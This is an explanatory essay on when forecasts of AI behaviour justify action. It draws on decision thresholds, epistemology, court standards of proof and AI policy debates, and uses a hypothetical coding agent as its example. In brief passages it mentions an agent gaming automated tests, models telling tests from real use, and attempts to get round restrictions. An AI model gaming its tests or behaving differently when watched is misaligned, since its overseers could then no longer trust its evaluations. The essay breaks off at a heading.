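# How much must be known before acting on forecasts of AI behaviour

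## What a forecast of AI behaviour says, and what a decision needs from it

A forecast of AI behaviour is a prediction of what an AI system, or a group of them, will do once people use it. Companies rely on these forecasts to decide whether to release a system, governments to write rules for it, and hospitals or software firms to decide how much work to hand over to it. Most of the forecasts in dispute concern general-purpose AI, which can write text, produce code and do many other tasks. Developers train these systems on large amounts of data rather than writing their rules by hand, so even they cannot always tell in advance how a new system will behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, compares the field with mature safety-critical industries, whose products often have to meet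 a numerical reliability standard. The report says that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

People have to decide anyway. How much they need to know first depends on the kind of forecast they have and on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do.

### Kinds of forecast

A motor insurer with a million customers can predict fairly closely how many will crash this year, and it sets its premiums by that number, but it cannot predict which of them will crash next Tuesday. A prediction about one driver on one day is an individual forecast, while a prediction of a rate, a total or a worst case over many drivers is an aggregate forecast. The insurer's aggregate forecast is fairly accurate because chance factors, such as a wet bend or a ringing phone, mostly average out over a million people. They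 average out less well when one cause, such as an ice storm, affects many drivers at once.

An outcome forecast predicts where a process ends without predicting the steps that lead there. If the insurer charges every customer less than the average customer claims, we can know that it will run out of money without knowing who will crash or in what order the bills will arrive. A risk model maps the causal path from a hazard to a harm and estimates the likelihood and severity of each stage. For example, worn tyres lengthen the braking distance, which turns some near misses into collisions, and some collisions injure people.

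The same kinds of forecast exist for a coding agent, a program that takes a task described in ordinary words and writes and runs code with little supervision. Suppose programmers run one such agent a million times a day.

- An individual forecast would be that the agent will delete a certain firm's customer records at three o'clock tomorrow. Nobody can make that forecast with any skill.
- An aggregate forecast would be that the agent deletes files it should have left alone in one run out of 100,000, which comes to ten such deletions a day.
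- An outcome forecast would be that a developer who goes on rewarding the agent for passing automatic tests will end up with an agent that games the tests, by whatever trick happens to work.
- A risk model would start from the agent's permission to change live data and follow the path through a misread instruction, a deletion and a failed backup to a hospital without its records.

As in an ice storm, many failures can happen at once, because every copy of the agent is the same model. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in a widely used model can spread to all the applications that depend on it.

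Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the link between single runs and totals a mathematical form. Any one output of a language model (the kind of system that underlies most chatbots and coding agents) either shows the behaviour in question or does not. But outputs vary from run to run even when the request stays the same, so each request has some probability of producing the behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this the request's elicitation probability, and one can estimate it by repeating the request many times and counting. They then define three quantities for a batch of n requests. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in the batch. The behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen cut-off. The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one request in the batch,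 with each run once, produces the behaviour:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The formula explains why a system can pass its tests and still fail in use. If each run of the coding agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous deletion, a test of 1,000 runs will show no disaster 99.9% of the time. Over a day of a million runs, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, though nobody could predict which run would cause it.

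### Precision, probability and confidence

When people call a forecast "uncertain", they may mean that it is vague, that it is improbable, or that little evidence supports it. Any one of these can be true of a forecast without the others.

Precision is how much a statement rules out. "The insurer will receive between 40,000 and 60,000 claims this year" is less precise than "the insurer will receive exactly 50,000", but more probable, because it is true whenever the exact statement is and in many other cases. A vague forecast may therefore be nearly certain, and may be enough to set a premium. Each detail added to a story about how an AI system goes wrong makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen as told.

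Probability is how likely the claim is to be true. When it expresses a person's degree of belief, philosophers call it a credence.

Confidence here means how much evidence supports a probability and how far new evidence could move it. Two equal probabilities can differ in confidence. Suppose an insurer puts the yearly chance of a claim at 5% for both ordinary cars and a new type of electric scooter, based on 5,000 claims among 100,000 drivers and one claim among 20 riders. Then 20 more drivers and 20 more riders sign up, and five people in each group make a claim. If the insurer pools the old and new data, its figure for cars stays at 5.0%, while its figure for scooters rises to 15%.

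Confidence depends on the quality of evidence as well as the amount, so a large number of good test results can deserve less confidence than the number suggests. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, notes that evidence can be incomplete, imprecise or from an unreliable source, and that these faults can compound. Incompleteness is a particular problem for AI systems. A laboratory may have a million test results and still know little about real use if users' requests differ from those in the tests (a distribution shift). Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did. Bengio and colleagues also report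 that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

### The action threshold

Evidence comes in degrees, while the decision to act is a yes or a no. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold as the link between the two: a probability above which acting is the better choice. The threshold follows from a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability of a harm, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of a precaution, and r the fraction of the expected loss that the precaution removes. Someone who does nothing faces an expected loss of pL. Someone who takes the precaution pays C and still faces what is left of the expected loss, which makes C + (1 − r)pL in all. The precaution is the cheaper course when C is smaller than rpL, that is, when

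p > C/(rL)

Weather forecasters have long used the simplest case, in which the precaution prevents the whole loss, so r is 1 and the threshold is C/L. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson consider a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss and conclude that the user should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. Such a user is right to act on a 15% forecast, even though the bad weather usually won't arrive. The threshold doesn't depend on the forecaster. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* explains that the best threshold for each user is that user's own ratio of cost to loss, so two people with different ratios can be right to respond differently to the same forecast.

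Doctors reached the same idea when working out when to treat a patient. In the classic model of Pauker and Kassirer, which *The threshold model revisited* restates, the threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. That probability is H/(H + B), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy patient and B is the net benefit of treating a sick one. (If H is C and B is rL − C, this is the formula above.) *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low threshold and a high one. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because the disease kills quickly. They want to be nearly 100% certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung, because the treatment is so toxic.

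For the coding agent, a safeguard costs 1 unit, the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and the safeguard reduces the expected loss by a fifth. The formula gives a threshold probability of 1/(0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%.

| Probability of disaster | Expected loss that the safeguard removes | Cost of the safeguard | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1 | Do without it |
| 1% | 2 | 1 | Adopt it |
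| 3% | 6 | 1 | Adopt it |
| 30% | 60 | 1 | Adopt it |

The decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold for acting. If that threshold is between 0.1% and 1%, two people who put the probability at 3% and 30% should do the same thing, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. The same tenfold difference matters when the estimates are 0.1% and 1%, because they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

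The threshold depends, however, on the precaution and the size of the possible loss. If the safeguard cost 100 units instead of 1, perhaps because it delayed the product for a long time, the threshold would rise to 50%, and neither the person at 3% nor the person at 30% should want it. If it still cost 1 unit but removed only 2% of the expected loss, the threshold would be 5%, and only the person at 30% should want it. With the original safeguard and a possible loss of a million units, the threshold would fall to 0.0005%, a probability so small that perhaps no one can estimate it. A dispute over how likely disaster is may therefore be decisive for one policy but irrelevant to another.

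The formula leaves out confidence in the forecast. This is correct for a choice that must be made now, once and for all, because a poorly supported 0.6% and a well-supported 0.6% are both above 0.5%. Confidence matters when the decision can wait. Suppose the poorly supported 0.6% represents an even chance that the true figure is 0.1% or 1.1%. Buying the safeguard today has an expected net gain of 0.2 units. Finding out the true figure first, and buying only if it is 1.1%, has an expected net gain of 0.6 units. The information is therefore worth 0.4 units, provided that it costs nothing and no harm can occur in the meantime. With the well-supported 0.6%, further study could not change the decision, so it would be worth nothing.

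### When the numbers are in dispute

The formula can be used only if someone can estimate its terms. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the model that relates the driving forces to each other, the probabilities to put into the model, and the value of the possible outcomes. Without a model, nobody can estimate r, the fraction a precaution removes. If the probabilities are not agreed, there is no figure for p, and people who value the outcomes differently will use different figures for L.

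The insurer would be in this position if a carmaker asked it to cover a fleet of driverless cars of an entirely new design. AI policymakers are arguably in it already. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, cites scenarios for AI up to 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The scenarios range from a plateau to an acceleration. The OECD treats them all as plausible but gives them no probabilities, because the evidence is too weak to exclude any.

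Lempert and colleagues advise decision-makers in such a position to look for a robust policy rather than the one that is best under the most likely forecast. A robust policy does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and by the values of the different parties. To find one, decision-makers should test each policy against hundreds to millions of computer-generated scenarios. Robust policies often adapt as information comes in. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* contrasts this approach with "predict-then-act" methods, which require a prediction before any action. The contrast is a little overdrawn, because disagreement about a probability affects the decision only when the estimates fall on different sides of the threshold. Two people who put the probability at 3% and 30% meet the definition of deep uncertainty, since they cannot agree on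 it, but by the simple threshold, both should still buy the cheap safeguard.

Where it does, the natural response is to wait for better evidence, but with AI, waiting carries its own risks. Bengio (2025), in the first *International AI Safety Report*, called this problem an "evidence dilemma". Because AI can advance quickly and unexpectedly, measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared "or even make mitigation impossible". The 2026 edition keeps the dilemma but gives slightly more weight to the risks of acting early. Bengio and colleagues now write that capabilities improve rapidly while evidence about risks "is slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Acting too early "can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", and waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm. They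 add elsewhere that early measures may themselves be harmful. A bad rule that nobody can later repeal costs more than its first year of compliance, so the new wording in effect raises C, the cost of acting.

In the example of the poorly supported 0.6% estimate, suppose the agent runs without the safeguard until a study settles the true figure. If a quarter of the total danger falls in that period, waiting still has the higher expected gain, about 0.33 units against 0.2 for acting at once. If half of it does, the expected gain from waiting falls to 0.05, and acting at once is better. The dilemma therefore has no general solution, because the better choice depends on how fast the evidence will come compared with the harm, and on how easily one can undo a precaution that proves useless.

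Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added the safeguards and released the models without proof of either danger or safety.

### Five answers

People disagree about how much one must know before acting on a forecast, and there are five common answers. The strictest is that one should act only on what one knows, so even a high probability may not be enough, much as a court may refuse to convict on statistics alone. Others are this strict only about costly rules, which they think need demonstrated evidence of harm rather than theory or speculation. A third group thinks a probability is enough if it is above the action threshold. For catastrophic and irreversible harms, some think a credible possibility justifies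 precautions even if nobody can reliably estimate its probability. The last answer is that one can sometimes be confident about where a process will end without being able to describe the path, and that this confidence is reason enough to act.

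## Whether one must know something before acting on it

The strictest answer is that one should act only on what one knows. The philosophers who defend a version of this rule apply it to people's reasons for acting, which makes it much less restrictive than if it applied to the actions themselves. In that case, it would stop almost anyone from acting on a forecast of AI behaviour, because forecasters rarely know that their forecasts will come true.

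### The knowledge norm

In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), the philosophers John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley propose that you should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if you know it is true. They begin with how people ordinarily criticise each other. When a man drops his health insurance because he feels healthy, his mother can tell him off because he doesn't know he won't fall ill. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing it is safe is, on the face of it, negligent, even if he is very confident and the needle turns out to be safe.

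Hawthorne and Stanley use a lottery to show why a high probability is not enough to act on. You hold a ticket in a draw with 10,000 tickets and a prize of $5,000, and someone offers you one cent for it. You reason that the ticket will lose and is therefore worth nothing, so you should take the cent. Your premise that it will lose is 99.99% probable, yet the reasoning is absurd. Hawthorne and Stanley say this is because you don't know the ticket will lose. A simpler explanation is that the ticket is worth 50 cents on average, so the offer is too low. But they also consider an offer of five dollars for a ticket worth two. Selling is then the right choice, and they think it would still be a mistake to sell because you believe the ticket will lose.

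Hawthorne and Stanley separate the choice from the reason for it, so they can allow people to act under uncertainty. Suppose a driver at a fork in the road thinks her restaurant is more likely to be on the left, and she has no way to check. They agree that she should turn left, but they say her reason should be that the restaurant is probably on the left. She can know this, for example because three of the five people she asked pointed that way. Whether someone believes that a thing is true or only that it is probable can affect what she does. Someone who believes that it will rain may cancel her walk, while someone who believes only that it will probably rain takes an umbrella.

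The rival view is that credence is enough. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that people often have to decide without knowing which option will turn out best. He argues that they should weigh their evidence and pick an option that is fairly likely to succeed and has fairly few drawbacks, judging the likelihood by their own credence. He and Hawthorne and Stanley would all send the driver left, but they disagree about credences based on little evidence. Suppose someone is 40% confident of rain and rushes out with an umbrella before she has time to learn what the chance of rain is. Hawthorne and Stanley say she breaks the norm, though excusably, while on the credence view she has done nothing that needs an excuse.

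Hawthorne and Stanley also hold the converse of their rule: when a choice depends on some claim, knowing the claim is enough to make it a proper reason. Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, rejects both the rule and its converse. In her best-known case, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient under anaesthetic, she reads the patient's notes before operating. A student asks a nurse whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. The nurse replies that of course she does, but that she shouldn't operate before checking, given the consequences of removing the wrong one. If the nurse is right, knowing a claim is sometimes not enough to make it a proper reason for acting.

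In Brown's other case, a woman looks up a train online and finds an express at 12.20. Unknown to her, a hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, which happens to list the same train. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but it is true partly by luck, so most philosophers would say that she doesn't know. It still seems reasonable for her to plan around the 12.20. Hawthorne and Stanley class such cases as excusable breaches of the norm. Brown finds this unconvincing, because nobody who learned of the hacking would say that the woman should have reasoned differently. Brown concludes that the standard varies with context and is sometimes knowledge, sometimes less and sometimes more. Other critics want a single, weaker standard. Littlejohn (2009), in *On Treating Something as a Reason for Action*, describes epistemologists as "lining up" to replace knowledge with some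 form of justified belief.

One reply to the surgeon case is that she stops knowing which kidney it is once so much depends on it. Fantl and McGrath defend a view of this kind in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, on which two people with equally good evidence can differ in what they know because more is at stake for one of them. Brown gives a counterexample in which almost nothing is at stake. Liz knows that she was born in England. Someone offers her a bet that pays a million-millionth of a penny if she was and costs her £3 if she wasn't. She should refuse, although losing £3 would hardly hurt her, because the bet has positive expected value only if her chance of being wrong is below about one in 300 trillion. Expected value explains the surgeon's behaviour just as easily, since reading the notes takes a minute and removing the wrong kidney could kill the patient. A developer who knows,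 in the everyday sense, that its coding agent is safe may likewise have good reason to test it again.

### Knowing that something is likely

Hawthorne and Stanley allow people to act on known probabilities, but they treat these as ordinary facts that a person can know. Sarah Moss goes further in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), arguing that a partial belief can itself be knowledge, just as a full belief can. Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (2017) illustrates the idea with a coin that has a 60% chance of landing heads. One person is 60% confident of heads because he knows the coin's bias. Another is 60% confident because she heard the figure from a reliable expert on coins, who this time made it up without inspecting the coin. Both have the right credence and good reason for it, but only the first has knowledge.

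People can know only what is true, and it is hard to see what could make it true that the restaurant is "probably" on the left, since it is either on the left or on the right. Easwaran (2018), reviewing *Probabilistic Knowledge*, calls this the biggest worry about the theory. Moss answers with a form of expressivism, roughly the view that a statement of probability expresses a state of mind instead of describing a further fact about the world. Hawthorne and Stanley give a less radical answer, that a claim's probability for a person depends on everything else the person knows.

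Moss's view also yields a rule for decisions, which Pettigrew explains with the example of an umbrella. Suppose the most you know is that the chance of rain is between 40% and 90%, and that an umbrella is worth carrying at 90% but not at 40%. A liberal theory of decision permits you either to take it or to leave it, while a conservative one permits neither. The choice is clear if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold for acting. If a safeguard is worth adopting once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.5%, someone who knows only that the chance is between 1% and 30% knows enough to adopt it.

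But even a range can be hard to know. About 0.7% of living people will die in the next year, but that may not be Pettigrew's own chance of dying, because he is a man of 35 and the rate among men, or among people of 35, may be quite different. On Moss's view, you don't know his chance unless you can rule out the relevant alternatives, and more alternatives become relevant as the stakes rise. Pettigrew applies this view to a doctor whose treatment cured 98% of patients in a trial and made 2% severely worse. If the illness is serious, she doesn't know that her own patient has a 98% chance of being cured, so that figure can't be her reason for treating him.

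This requirement seems too strict if the doctor has no better evidence and the untreated illness is likely to kill. She may still know something vaguer, such as that patients like hers usually do better with the treatment than without it, and that may be enough to decide. Similarly, if a laboratory measures its coding agent's failure rate across all users, a hospital with unusual files and instructions can't tell its own rate from that figure, but it may know enough to insist on backups.

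### Who decides how much evidence is enough

Scientists face a version of the same problem when they accept or reject a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Philosophers call the risk of error in doing so inductive risk. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that no amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much more certain that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists have to make ethical judgements as part of their work.

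Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. He argued that one finding may inform many decisions, and no single verdict on whether a polio vaccine is free of live virus could suit both a doctor about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a monkey. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% thereby accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey answered that having a credence is different from accepting a claim about it.

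Heather Douglas reopened the question in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that scientists make value judgements long before they report a probability, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her main example is research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times disagreed about which showed cancer. Classifying borderline slides as cancerous leads to more false alarms but fewer missed cancers. Pathologists cannot avoid this choice by reporting a probability, because the probability depends on how they classify the slides.

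Testers of coding agents make the same kind of choice when they decide whether an ambiguous run counts as an attempt to get round a restriction. They can partly preserve Jeffrey's division of labour by publishing the rate of such attempts under both a strict and a lenient definition. If they publish only one figure, readers who use it are relying on the testers' view of which error is worse.

### What high stakes change

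In Rudner's example, the danger that a drug is poisonous means that people need stronger evidence to sell it, but weaker evidence to keep it off the shelves. The same is true in Hawthorne and Stanley's examples, where the man with health insurance needs to know that he won't fall ill if that is to be his reason for cancelling the policy, but doesn't need to know that he will fall ill in order to keep it. So the knowledge norm doesn't support the idea that precautions must wait until somebody knows that harm is coming. It counts at least as much against a developer who releases a system on the ground that nothing will go wrong, without knowing that this is true.

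Sometimes acting and waiting are both dangerous. If the surgeon's patient were bleeding to death and the notes were in another building, she should operate from memory. A government deciding whether to shut down a model that hospitals rely on may be in a similar position, because patients could suffer either way. The rule "don't act until you know" doesn't help here. The government can only compare how likely each error is and how bad it would be.

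In the threshold formula, p > C/(rL), doubling both the possible loss L and the cost C of the precaution doesn't change the threshold, but it doubles the value of finding out more before choosing, provided there is time to do so. This is probably the best explanation of the surgeon's pause. A quick check is worth more when a mistake would be terrible, even though she has no special reason to doubt her memory.

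### Proof in court

Courts have long adjusted the standard of proof to how bad an error would be. In the United States, the plaintiff in an ordinary civil case must prove a claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. For some graver matters, such as confining someone to a psychiatric hospital, judges require clear and convincing evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt, but a rough one follows from the English jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the probability of guilt must be above 10/11, or about 91%, to justify a conviction.

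The Blue Bus puzzle suggests that legal standards of proof are not simply probabilities. If they were, a plaintiff could win a civil case with any evidence that took the probability above 50%. In the puzzle, a bus forces a driver off the road at night and disappears. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town, and there is no other evidence. It is 80% likely that one of the company's buses was responsible, yet most people think the driver should lose if she sues the company. If a witness who is right 80% of the time had said the bus was blue, most would think the driver should win. The puzzle grew out of *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which a Massachusetts court refused to let a jury infer whose bus it was from the fact that only one company had a franchise to run a bus line on that street.

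Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), attributed the difference to a causal link between the evidence and the event. If the witness is right, she says "blue" because the bus was blue. The company's share of the traffic has no such connection with this accident. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), call the witness's evidence sensitive because she would probably not have said that the bus was blue if it had belonged to someone else. The Blue Bus Company would still have had 80% of the buses in that case, so its market share is not sensitive evidence. Sensitivity is often thought to be necessary for knowledge, but they don't think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. Their argument is about incentives. If courts relied on market share, the Blue Bus Company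 would pay for every unexplained accident however carefully its drivers drove, and its smaller rivals would never pay.

Moss's explanation is moral. As Easwaran describes it, you can know that a bird is yellow because 90% of the birds that make its call are yellow, but you can't know that a man at a rodeo stole his seat just because 90% of the people there stole theirs. When we judge a person, we ought to keep in mind that he may differ from the group, and statistics alone can't rule that out. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suggests that Moss's view may allow courts to hold a company liable on market share alone, because less is at stake morally than in a criminal conviction.

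Courts have occasionally done something similar. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over harm from DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but could no longer tell which company had made it. The Supreme Court of California allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. This avoids the worst of the incentive problem, since each company, however small, pays only for its own share of the harm.

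### Rules for a whole class of products

A regulator can limit a product without showing that a particular company harmed a particular person. In 1973, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to gradually reduce the lead in petrol, under a law that covered emissions that "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers of lead additives objected that the agency had not proved any actual harm. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the order by a narrow majority. The judges reasoned that endangering people means putting them at risk, and that risk depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a fairly small chance of grave harm can be enough. They also allowed the agency to rely on studies that were suggestive but individually inconclusive.

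Four years later, the Supreme Court was stricter in the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the agency presumed that any level of a carcinogen was unsafe unless someone showed otherwise. The Court struck down the new limit. The leading opinion, which four of the nine justices supported at least in its main parts, held that the agency first had to show that the old level more likely than not posed a significant risk to workers. The agency could not act merely because industry had failed to prove that the old level was safe.

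The two decisions differ less about how probable a harm must be than about how well an agency must support its estimate. The leading opinion in the Benzene case suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, though clearly not a one-in-a-billion chance, so the harm did not have to be more likely than not. An agency could therefore satisfy the judges by showing that there was probably a risk of one in a thousand. This is close to what Moss and Hawthorne and Stanley would require, since the standard of proof applies to a claim about probability and not to the harm itself. When the evidence can't settle how large the risk is, the *Ethyl* judges would let the agency act on a reasoned judgement, while under the Benzene ruling it would lose. This is partly because the judges were reading different statutes, but they also disagreed about who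 should bear the consequences of ignorance.

The judges in both cases did not require the kind of evidence missing from the Blue Bus puzzle. Nobody had to trace a particular child's illness to a particular refinery. A limit on lead rests on the claim that leaded petrol as a class does a certain amount of damage, and statistics are direct evidence for that kind of claim.

The same distinction applies to AI developers. Suppose one developer's coding agent wrongly deletes files in one run out of 100,000, and a hospital that uses the agent loses its records. A human administrator could also have deleted them. The failure rate doesn't show that the agent did it, and a court that fined the developer based on the rate alone would repeat the mistake in the Blue Bus case. It should look for logs or other evidence that would probably have looked different if the administrator had been responsible.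 But if other agents fail at similar rates, that is a good reason to require every developer of coding agents to provide backups, even if nobody finds out what happened at the hospital.

Penalties and rules are not always easy to tell apart. A ban on a product that only one company makes can hurt that company as much as a fine. A careful developer may also object that regulators took the failure rate from its competitors' agents, much as Pettigrew might object to the death rate for all living people. Regulators can partly answer this objection by exempting developers who show that their own agents fail less often.

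## The view that costly rules need demonstrated evidence

Some researchers and investors think governments should not impose costly rules against the risk of an AI catastrophe until someone has produced better evidence that the risk is real, because no such catastrophe has happened and there are no victims to study. When the EPA limited leaded petrol, by contrast, it could study people who had been breathing the exhaust for decades. Many who hold this view would still accept inexpensive rules now, especially rules that require companies to disclose what they know.

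### What a state owes the people it restricts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case on political legitimacy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay for the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they point out that a government that restricts people because of a forecast owes them a reason, unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The forecaster has to supply the reason, since officials can't explain a number that its author hasn't explained to them. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can give such a reason for the probability of human extinction from AI, because the estimates are too unreliable.

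John Rawls defended a similar principle in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought citizens who settle basic political questions should appeal to reasons that others can accept, and to scientific conclusions only when these are uncontroversial.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a ban on open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The ban would fall mainly on the people and companies that benefit from such models, and they could fairly ask why they should make a sacrifice for a speculative future risk. The burden of proof therefore falls on people who want restrictions. They must defend their risk estimates, including against the suspicion that the estimates are too high, while opponents don't have to prove that the risk is small. The argument covers only public policy. A hospital can refuse to use a coding agent because of a hunch, since it isn't forcing anyone else to do the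 same.

But people can also reasonably ask for a justification when they are put at risk. If hospitals come to depend on a coding agent, their patients bear a risk they never agreed to. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a state needs a better reason to forbid something than to permit it. That is a good reply for most products, because courts can compensate the injured and lawmakers can correct the rules afterwards, but it is much weaker when nobody could escape or repair the harm.

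A reader of the essay questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. If forecasts in this area are as poor as they say, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. Their rule about the burden of proof determines which side loses when there is too little evidence, but it does not ensure that the result will be safe.

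### Marginal risk

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from their existing rules for computers only once they understand the marginal risk of AI compared with the computer systems people already use.

This comparison stops people from blaming AI for dangers that would exist without it. Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes files in one task out of 100,000. If human programmers make the same mistake in one task out of 120,000, the agent adds only one wrongful deletion per 600,000 tasks. If they make it in one out of 50,000, handing their work to the agent reduces wrongful deletions. However, an average error rate can hide the risk of many failures at once. All copies of an agent can fail together, so the agent may add this risk even if it makes fewer mistakes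 overall.

"Marginal risk" also has two meanings. Casado uses it for a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change of policy. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. If AI doubled the amount of fraud, the marginal risk would be large in the second sense but perhaps zero in Casado's, because fraud is not a new class of risk.

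Casado's example of a genuine marginal risk is the internet worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. His examples of false alarms are GPT-2, an early language model that many people called too dangerous to release, and the fear that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election. These cases are a good reason not to trust every alarm, but they are weak evidence about much more capable systems. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Although this was a demonstration rather than an outbreak, it looks like a marginal risk even in Casado's sense.

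Casado has a financial interest in the outcome. At an event that Fortune (2024) covered, he said that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias, and that he hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future. *How Should AI Be Regulated*, published more recently by his firm, a16z, says that existing law may fall short in some cases, and that any new law should then define the marginal risk it addresses.

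### Stronger evidence for harder commitments

Bommasani and 16 other academics published their statement in September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047. The governor vetoed the bill, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The academics wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

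The same statement also recommends several measures without waiting for such evidence. It calls for developers to disclose more about their models, and for early-warning systems as soon as possible, on the forecast that much riskier models will appear in the near future. It therefore supports acting on a forecast when the action commits society to little.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, comes close to defining "highly committal". Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that are only anticipated, or if something less restrictive would work. It is also more extraordinary if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse, or if officials impose it by emergency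 powers rather than normal lawmaking. None of these features rules a measure out, but each one means it needs stronger justification. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call export controls on computer chips modest, and they object much more strongly to licences that would let governments decide which models anyone may release.

The threshold formula, p > C/(rL), gives part of the reason why costlier rules should need stronger evidence. With 1,000 units at stake, the coding agent's safeguard was justified above a probability of 0.5%. At the same stakes, a duty to report wrongful deletions that costs 0.05 units and removes 2% of the expected loss would be justified above 0.25%, while a ban that costs 100 units and removes 80% of the expected loss would be justified only above 12.5%.

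How hard a rule is to reverse also affects how much evidence should support the probability. If the reporting duty proves useless, lawmakers can repeal it next year with little harm done, but a ban may have closed the company by then. Lawmakers who impose a ban give up most of the benefit of later evidence, so they have more reason to wait for that evidence first, if waiting is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite US controls on encryption software as a precedent. The government once restricted exports of this software, proposed that all of it should have a back door for officials, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls on AI to erode within months as rivals catch up, which would tempt governments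 to impose ever harsher ones. They would rather spend money on resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software and by screening orders for synthetic biology. These defences help whether or not the attacker uses AI, and they barely restrict AI companies.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets a higher bar. It counts only research that has withstood wide scrutiny and replication, and it objects to the idea of an "evidence dilemma". It still supports cheap, general preparation, such as Finland's for unforeseen crises. A commenter replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and that nobody has rigorous evidence for it either. The author answered that the money could go to causes with proven benefits. That may be right for a charity with a fixed budget, but a government considering whether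 to make companies test their models isn't usually choosing between that and some proven cause.

### Who gets to look for the evidence

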